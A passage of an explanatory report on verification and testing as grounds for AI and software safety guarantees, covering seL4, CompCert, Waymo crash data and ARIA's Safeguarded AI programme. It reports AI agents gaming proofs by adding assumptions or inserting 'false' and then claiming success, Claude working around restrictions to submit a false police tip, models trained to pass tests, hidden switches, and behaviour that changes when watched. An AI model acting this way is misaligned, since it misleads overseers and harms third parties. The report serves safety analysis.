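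Boeing arranged the software of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots, in a similar way. The red team couldn't disrupt it either, and the safety pilot on a test flight noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

These trials show only what one team could do in a few weeks. DARPA also excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. The first trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from proof, because the researchers also added authentication to an aircraft that had none and rewrote much of its code in safer languages. The second trial is better evidence that proof helped, because the attackers already controlled one part of the computer and seL4 had to confine them to it.

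The kernel's guarantee holds whatever the camera software does, so an unverified AI model could replace that software, as with the Airlock. But isolation doesn't prevent bad decisions. If the helicopter relied on the camera software to choose a landing site, the software could choose a bad one without leaving its compartment. In the final phase, the researchers therefore added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Hostile software could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal mechanic loaded it or it came installed on a camera.

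### Where testers found the faults

Compilers allow a clean comparison between verified and unverified software, because many of them do the same job. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert, a compiler for most of C, together with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. Fisher and colleagues put the work at three person-years, while *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) gives six for the proofs.

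*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. Over three years, the team used it to report more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In CompCert, the mistranslations came from an early version's front end, the part that reads the source program. The proof did not cover that part at the time.

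*A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues on a later version of CompCert. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no mistranslations, despite spending about six years of processor time on it. CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the optimising stages of all the other compilers.

CompCert could also fail by stopping with an internal error. In a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer recalls that Csmith found several such cases after the compiler gained a new type of large integer. These cases didn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces a result, so CompCert was sound but incomplete in the terms used earlier.

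In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that coordinate the copies are notoriously hard to get right.

| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
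|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

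Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. Most of the other bugs they found came from a few hundred lines of connecting code that made false assumptions. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its connecting code sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code.

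One of the 11 bugs was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program, and it crashed the server. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code ran out of memory while listing the requests that computer had missed. The proof established that the list would be correct but assumed unlimited memory to build it.

The flaw in IronFleet's specification was harder to notice because the system worked. Its code ignored repeated requests, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count the requirement as part of their specification. A bank that used such a system without reading the specification closely could process the same payment twice.

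### Faults in recent and AI-written proofs

The faults in newer verified software follow a similar pattern. Both flaws in the AI-written compression library described earlier were outside the proof. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 156-byte file could trigger either flaw by falsely declaring an enormous size. The archive reader used the declared size without checking it and tried to allocate more memory than the computer had. With an even larger number, the calculation inside Lean's runtime overflowed, and the runtime allocated about 23 bytes for data of almost any length.

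*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes the most detailed case so far, a set of checkers for the results of programs called solvers. Security analysts often use solvers to show that no attack of a certain kind exists. If a solver finds an attack, anyone can check it, but if it reports that none exists, there is nothing to check. Philipp had the solvers produce certificates and had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified programs to check them. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of verified code in the programming language Rust. People reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs.

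The checkers exposed errors in widely used tools, including solvers that reported no solution when one existed. One solver, Sundance, ignored commands that cancel earlier parts of a question, so it produced a valid proof that a different question from the one in the file had no solution.

Philipp also planted faults in the checkers to see whether verification would catch them. In an early version, swapping two commands at the end made a checker print "verified" for every certificate it had rejected. The altered program still passed verification because the theorem covered the checker's decision but not the line that printed the result. The agents later extended the proof to cover which message the checker prints.

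Another planted fault made an unverified part of the program read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to", and the agents' own tests missed it. Philipp concludes that agents produce plausible evidence for incorrect work, and that only checks they can't influence count as evidence.

Proofs themselves occasionally contain errors. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) criticises libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen describes as verified. It reports two bugs in the mathematical specification of one algorithm and a third in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation called complete. Cryspen had traced two earlier problems, one to a substitute for a processor instruction and the other to an unverified wrapper. A buyer who saw only the word "verified" could not have known which parts of the library it covered.

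### How AI has changed the cost

In 2017 Fisher and colleagues listed the expertise and labour that proofs require, and the speed of verified programs, among the main obstacles to wider use. They cited a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Verified programs also tended to run somewhat slower, because every shortcut in the code needs its own proof. The verified kernel seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

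AI has removed much of the labour of writing machine-checked proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents working under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had taken 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages.

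The nearest equivalent for software is also from October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests important software by feeding it vast numbers of generated inputs, but Claude still found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), their total length is about 375 times that of the seL4 proofs and specifications.

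This doesn't provide as much assurance as 375 verified kernels would, because a machine may take many more lines than a person to prove the same thing, and security properties are weaker than the full correctness that Klein and colleagues proved. For example, a library can avoid every forbidden use of memory and still return the wrong answer.

AI can also do the harder kind of proof. In Kan (2026), *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Iris is a public project whose developers had already stated and proved these lemmas, so the model didn't have to come up with the statements and may have been trained on some of the proofs.

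When proofs take less work, engineers can verify parts of a system they used to assume were correct. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof, written by AI models with expert guidance, that covers everything a complete Linux program does on an Intel-type processor. The proof includes the standard library that such programs depend on, which is the kind of surrounding code where Fonseca and colleagues found many faults.

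Verified code can be fast. Lean (2026) describes SampCert, which Amazon uses to add random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof and generates one common type of noise over twice as fast as a popular unverified library.

AI may help long-run guarantees most by making proofs easier to maintain. At Microsoft, engineers are rewriting the company's main cryptographic library in Rust while others verify the code as it changes. If AI agents can repair a proof within days of a code change, developers will have less reason to abandon the proof after the first release. The same advances also help attackers, since AI can now find and exploit bugs easily. ARIA, a British research agency, has turned its programme on guaranteed AI towards cybersecurity, as a later section explains.

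### Why specifications become the bottleneck

Software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what has to be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and mathematicians agreed on that statement centuries before anyone could prove it. Fisher and colleagues point out that a compiler has a fairly short definition of correctness, which is that the output must behave like the input, but that nobody can define a correct kernel concisely.

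Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months writing seL4's abstract specification and 11 person-years on the proofs specific to the kernel. If AI cut the proof effort by 99% and left the specification effort unchanged, the proofs would take less than six person-weeks, and the specification would account for most of the remaining work. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that effort has already begun to shift from proofs to specifications.

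*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains why the remaining work is hard to automate. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A verifier can prove that a program does either, but only the person who asked knows which one they wanted.

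Experts can miss a bad specification even when the intention is clear. In another of Lahiri's examples, a program must find the elements that two lists have in common. An AI wrote a specification requiring that everything in the result occur in both lists and that nothing occur in the result twice. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

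Lahiri's remedy is to test the specification before anyone writes the program. A tester takes inputs with a known answer, such as the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] with the answer [2, 3], and replaces the answer with a wrong one. If the specification accepts the wrong answer, it is too weak. This method exposed the flaw in the example specification, but it can reveal only the kinds of mistake the tester thinks to try.

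People can also settle ambiguities by answering questions. TiCoder shows its user small examples on which different versions of a program give different results, and the user says which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark exercises, this raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Lahiri considers it an open question what the equivalent would be for a machine-learning system.

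AI can draft specifications too, but somebody has to check that the drafts mean what people intended. Conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Official documents can also be wrong. Philipp's reviewers found a misplaced parenthesis in the published standard for solvers' input language, and another passage that, taken literally, contradicted a leading solver on 12,867 inputs.

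Handing proofs to AI also removes a check that people used to make unintentionally. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the design, and roughly half of them corrected mistakes. People found these mistakes because they had to understand why a proof was failing. An AI agent whose only goal is a successful proof may find it easier to weaken the specification.

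Some AI systems have already cheated on proofs. Philipp cites a coding agent that got past failing parts of a proof by adding an assumption and then reported success. A model in another project learned to insert the assumption "false", from which any statement follows. Philipp's setup therefore stops agents from editing a specification after people have approved it. Philipp notes that this can also preserve a specification that was wrong from the start.

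*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, discusses how to check an AI's claims to have found attacks on codes. If an attack recovers a secret key within hours, anyone can check it by running it. A claim to have sped up an impractical attack somewhat is harder to check. A proof in Lean can help, but its value depends heavily on the theorem's wording. Judging that wording often takes an expert, and expert readers are scarce in specialised fields.

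### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

A guarantee can also fail even if the program, its surroundings and its users' needs stay the same. Most security proofs in modern cryptography, for example, are conditional. They show that anyone who could break a code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe would take far too long to solve.

If the best known method for solving the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 11 trillion years to solve it. If somebody discovers a method that takes 2⁶⁴ steps, the same computer needs 18 seconds. The code then no longer protects anything, even though its security proof is still correct.

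Nobody has proved that the problems behind widely used public-key cryptography are hard. Such a proof would generally also show that P ≠ NP. We believe they are hard because capable people have searched for a fast method for years without finding one. This evidence is a kind of test result, and AI has greatly increased the amount of testing.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two improved attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

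Anthropic (2026) later disclosed more serious findings in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Unlike the water tank's valve, a mathematical problem doesn't change with age. Any guarantee that depended on these problems being harder than they are was unfounded from the start, and inspecting the software could not have revealed this.

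Guarantees that seem unrelated to cryptography can also depend on such assumptions. Researchers in DARPA's programme proved that their quadcopter discards messages without valid authentication. If an attacker learned to forge the authentication, the quadcopter would obey the forged messages and the theorem would still be true. The same applies to the signatures that Ammann would use to tie a proof to a particular AI system. A verified cryptographic library has this limit too, because its proof shows that the program carries out an algorithm correctly, not that the algorithm is hard to break.

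Engineers can prepare by making the cryptography easy to replace. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which depend on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Like the older methods, the new standards assume that certain problems are hard, and the attack on HAWK shows that a design meant to resist quantum computers can fail early. Replacement also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded under a weak method, because they can keep the copies and read them once they learn how to break it.

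## What tests and operating records can establish

Confidence in AI systems usually comes from tests, in which developers run a system many times and count the failures. Developers can test networks of any size, including those that nobody can verify. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and on how closely they resemble future use.

### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if *p* were greater than 3/*n*. A record of *n* runs without a failure therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

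After 300 failure-free runs the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A single failure among the *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. For a machine that runs continuously, we can count hours instead of runs, so 3,000 failure-free hours give a bound of one failure per 1,000 hours.

The rule assumes that the system stays the same, that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases it will meet in use, and that testers notice every failure. If they notice only one failure in ten, a clean record supports a bound of 30/*n*.

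### One catastrophe in a billion hours

A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To support that figure at 95% confidence, a single unit would have to run without failing for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
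| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The target is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation target excludes software faults, and they object to exempting software when engineers quantify other risks.

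In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined several ways to shorten the tests. One is to test many units at once, but they write that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. Another is to test faster than real time, which helps a great deal if the system rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. Faster testing doesn't help with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity.

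Engineers can also try to predict reliability from the rate at which they find bugs. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its first bugs, and assumed that this trend would continue. They calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This figure happens to match the one above but comes from a different calculation.

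Further testing brings diminishing returns because testers find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system, in which almost twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester is unlikely to find any particular one of these faults, but a program with a thousand of them would fail about once every five years.

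### Backups that fail together

Several unreliable parts can make a reliable whole if they fail independently. Suppose three programs, written by separate teams, vote on each decision, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. Ordinary testing can establish each program's error rate, and the rate of joint errors can then be calculated by multiplication.

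Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

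Testing can't easily rule out such shared errors when they are rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A hundred-year test would probably not reveal any joint failures. AI developers who use one language model to check another face the same difficulty, because models trained on much the same text may fail on the same inputs.

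### A clean past and a longer future

The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but people usually want to know how long a system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the odds of this for an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate. If a system has run for a time *t₀* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*).

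After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is only 9%, and we can be 99% confident only about the next ten hours. A test record alone supports 99% confidence for about a hundredth of its length. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a test of the same length with no failures.

An observer with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests a system for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million without failure, must have held essentially that belief before the test began.

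A developer's past successes are one possible reason to expect its next product to be reliable. If a method has produced *n* reliable products out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next product will also be reliable is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last ten AI models all turned out to be safe could therefore claim only about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be. Even that figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other, which is doubtful if the new one is much more capable.

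Proof is another possible reason. Littlewood and Strigini expected that it might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case. The records of seL4 and CompCert suggest that proof now gives this assurance for a few of these problems.

A repair that removes one fault may introduce a worse one, so failure-free operation before the repair provides little evidence about the repaired system. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the software for a long time again. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

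### 271 million miles without a driver

Operating records still work well when failures are common enough to count and there is something to compare them with. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has one of the largest operating records of any AI system.

In September 2026 Waymo announced an analysis of more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. It covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with an estimated 1,000 or more for human drivers. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

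These differences are too large to be due to chance, but an unfair comparison could explain them. Waymo raises the human rate by nearly half because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82% less frequent, with no such adjustment. The analysis gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where Waymo drives most, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

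The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The rate for all crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

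An average can also hide large differences between kinds of crash. In Waymo's data, the rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than human drivers' rate, but the rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48% lower. The human rates cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Even if there had been no fatal crashes in the 271 million miles, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for American drivers in general. The record is therefore strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

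### When the conditions change

The figures apply only to surface streets. Waymo also ran driverless rides on freeways in some cities, but it had driven too few freeway miles to include. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 because the cars had trouble detecting construction zones. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases in which cars had entered closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year.

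On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that earlier fixes had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every state but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

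The 82% figure doesn't cover freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict it. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it wouldn't have counted as an injury crash even if the analysis had included freeways. Regulators acted on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, and injury counts don't measure such dangers.

The incident on Route 101 also shows why miles driven by a fleet may be weaker evidence than the same number of miles driven by separate people. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread a barrier in the same way, while one human driver's mistake tells us little about what the next driver will do. If a new kind of barrier appeared across a city overnight, many cars could fail before anyone corrected the software. The 3/*n* rule assumes independent runs, so it doesn't account for these shared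 failures.

Changes to the software weaken the evidence too. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Suppose a release drives ten million miles before the next one replaces it. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a useful comparison, but only about two with serious injuries. Evidence about serious injuries must therefore come mostly from earlier versions. Waymo uses a safety case, which a later section covers, rather than the record alone to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

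Similar limits apply to weather and place. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the data don't support a claim about driving in it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit, since no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Waymo's claim meets this standard fairly well because the company states which places, roads and types of crash the claim covers. Shortening it to "driverless cars are safer than people" drops most of those conditions.

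### Testing a model that people use for everything

A general-purpose AI model has no defined setting comparable to "surface streets in five cities". People use it to write code, ask about their health and run errands on the internet. They also keep finding new uses, and no one can draw a fair sample of those in advance.

Unlike aircraft makers, developers of such models can run thousands of copies at once, so a million test conversations are feasible. If all of them went well and were typical of real use, the failure rate would be at most about three in a million. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day could still have 3,000 failures a day. Somebody also has to judge whether each test answer was harmful, which can take much longer than producing it.

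Test scores may also overstate how reliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, consists of 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the same question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can do.

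The stricter score is more relevant to safety, because a person who relies on an AI agent needs it to be right every time. A model that is right 97% of the time on each independent step completes fifty steps without an error only 22% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also found that visual perception accounted for 73% of errors, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An average over all questions would therefore be a poor guide for someone who uses a model mainly to read medical scans.

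Neither score estimates how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the questions came from known weak points. Even a perfect score on all 544 questions would support an upper bound of about 0.55% on the error rate, and only for questions chosen in the same way.

### Training for the test

A test also loses value when developers use it to improve the model. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 300 cases, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing every case, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. If the company releases that version and reports the result, the 3/*n* rule suggests a failure rate of at most 1%, but the result is no evidence that this version is better than the other 19. The usual remedy is to run a new test that wasn't used to choose the version.

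Training on cases that resemble the test creates a bigger gap between scores and behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of making older Claude models behave better. Training a model directly on cases like those in one test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Someone who saw only the test score could have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer in general.

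The same work also found that training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but developers can find out whether it has only by testing situations they did not train for, and they can't test all of them.

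### When tests reach the real world

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

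Some of these actions happened during tests, which are supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before it can affect anyone. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, because customers' agents visit live websites. Testers can use a simulated police website to see whether a model would submit a false tip, but they have to anticipate that behaviour to build the site.

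Nobody detected and reported the false tip for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Until then, a count of known failures would have left it out. A car crash leaves visible damage, whereas a false statement on a website may look like any other message. The assumption that testers notice every failure is therefore much less safe for AI agents than for cars.

### Do finite tests show anything about the future?

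In *"Interpretability" and "alignment" are fool's errands* (2024), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no testing, however extensive or well designed, can show that a large language model is aligned with human values. If a model has behaved well in every test so far, that fits the hypothesis that it will always behave well. But it fits equally well with the hypothesis that the model will behave well until 1 January 2030 and badly afterwards, or until 2 January, or until a user mentions a certain song. For every hypothesis of lasting good behaviour, there are endlessly many in which the model later behaves badly.

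Arvan builds on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't determine from this evidence alone which pattern will continue. As discussed earlier, an auditor who can only send questions to a model faces a similar problem, because two models may give the same answers to every question asked and different answers to the next.

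Arvan is right that finite tests can't guarantee that a model will behave well in every case or over the long run. But Arvan also concludes that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, because there are so many more ways to be misaligned. This doesn't follow, since the number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely they are. Even infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. For example, someone might give lasting good behaviour a probability of one half and the alternatives a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on, which add up to the other half.

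Another problem with the argument is that it would undermine every conclusion people draw from experience. For example, all past experience of eating bread is consistent with the hypothesis that bread will become poisonous next Tuesday, but nobody concludes that it probably will.

If we know something about how a device works, we can often rule out failures that we couldn't rule out by testing alone. A pocket calculator could pass every test today and still give wrong answers from 2030 onwards. But if someone inspects its circuit and finds no clock, they can dismiss that possibility, because the calculator has no way to track the date. The same knowledge helps us judge whether a test is fair. Engineers who know that a bridge bends in proportion to its load can test it with a few weights and predict how much it will bend under others.

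This reply is weaker for large language models, because people know much less about how they work. A model can often infer the date from its instructions or a news page. Szász and colleagues planted hidden switches in small networks, which shows that such switches are possible in practice. Training also gives some reason to expect behaviour that depends on being watched, which makes it a more serious possibility than poisonous bread. Developers can reward only the behaviour they see, so a model that behaves well whenever somebody is checking may receive the same rewards as one that always behaves well.

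Arvan expects no help from interpretability, since researchers who look inside a network also make a finite number of observations. Most current work on large models does have this limit, because it measures a network's activity on sample texts. But a proof can cover every input in a range, and verification tools produce such proofs for small networks. Engineers can also rule out some behaviours without understanding the whole model. If they run it in a sealed environment that contains no information about the date, its behaviour can't depend on the date, whatever the network has learned.

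## A programme put to the test: Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2026

The largest public attempt to produce safety guarantees for AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, designed the programme and directed it until April 2026. By mid-2026 ARIA had cancelled much of the original plan and dropped the programme's political aim. It made these decisions because AI was improving faster than ARIA had expected and an international agreement on how to use AI seemed less likely, not because a proof or experiment had failed.

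### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began with the limits of testing, which can't cover all the ways users will connect a model to other software. He wanted to bound the probability of harm for every starting condition in an infinite family. One of his sample specifications requires a probability below one in 10,000 that an AI controller harms anyone who would have been safe if it had done nothing.

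A "gatekeeper" built from frontier models, the most capable models available, would establish such bounds. Some copies of a model would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would audit every change. Engineers would train another copy as a controller that is easy to verify, while other copies searched for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small, verified program would check the proof, and nobody would deploy the controller unless the proof passed.

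Dalrymple divided the work into three parts, each meant to answer a common objection.

| Objection | Planned answer | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write world models and specifications | In development, with more money than planned |
| A provably safe system would not be competitive | A simulated controller with a proven risk bound that outperforms uncertified ones | Cancelled in November 2025 |
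| Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that relies on one in its daily work | Second phase for physical systems cancelled; security software comes first |

He wanted a single, tightly secured organisation to do the machine-learning work in the second row. A method for making AI follow any specification would also help people whose specifications are harmful.

The plan's most ambitious goal was political. Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would convince scientists around the world that people could use the most capable AI only inside systems with guarantees and still profit from it. Rival powers might then all agree to this restriction, and use the restricted AI to build defences against rogue AI (AI that escapes human control) until it was safe to lift the restriction.

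Such an agreement is stable if no party can gain by breaking it alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Whether it is stable depends on how likely each party thinks a disaster is, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the restricted path is worth 60 to each of two powers if both keep to it, while a power that breaks away gets 100 if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster. For a power that puts the chance of disaster at 50%, breaking away is worth 50, so it keeps the agreement, but for one that puts the chance at 10%, breaking away is worth 90, so it doesn't.

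Making the restricted path shorter or more profitable would raise the figure of 60. In Dalrymple's model, the agreement could hold if the restricted path lasted less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value unrestricted AI could produce. He noted that this result depended on the model's assumptions.

In August 2024 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) added a section on international cooperation, which suggested joint workshops, working groups and shared funding. These would help researchers work together but are far less than a treaty on how anyone may deploy AI.

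### Two cancellations

ARIA opened the machine-learning part to applicants in April 2025. It planned to pay up to five teams to work on detailed proposals for three and a half months, after which it would give £18 million to one non-profit organisation. It cancelled the competition in November, shortly before the final applications were due.

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple explains why the £18 million went to the tools instead of to a team. He had told colleagues that he would probably select no team, because he expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he had expected, both in his own judgement and in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why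 they shouldn't stop the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed.

The next year's results support this forecast for software. By October 2026 Claude had written the proofs about open-source libraries described earlier, without needing a British non-profit to train it. But the cancelled work also included building world models of physical systems and training controllers that are easy to verify. Success with software doesn't show that frontier models can do either well.

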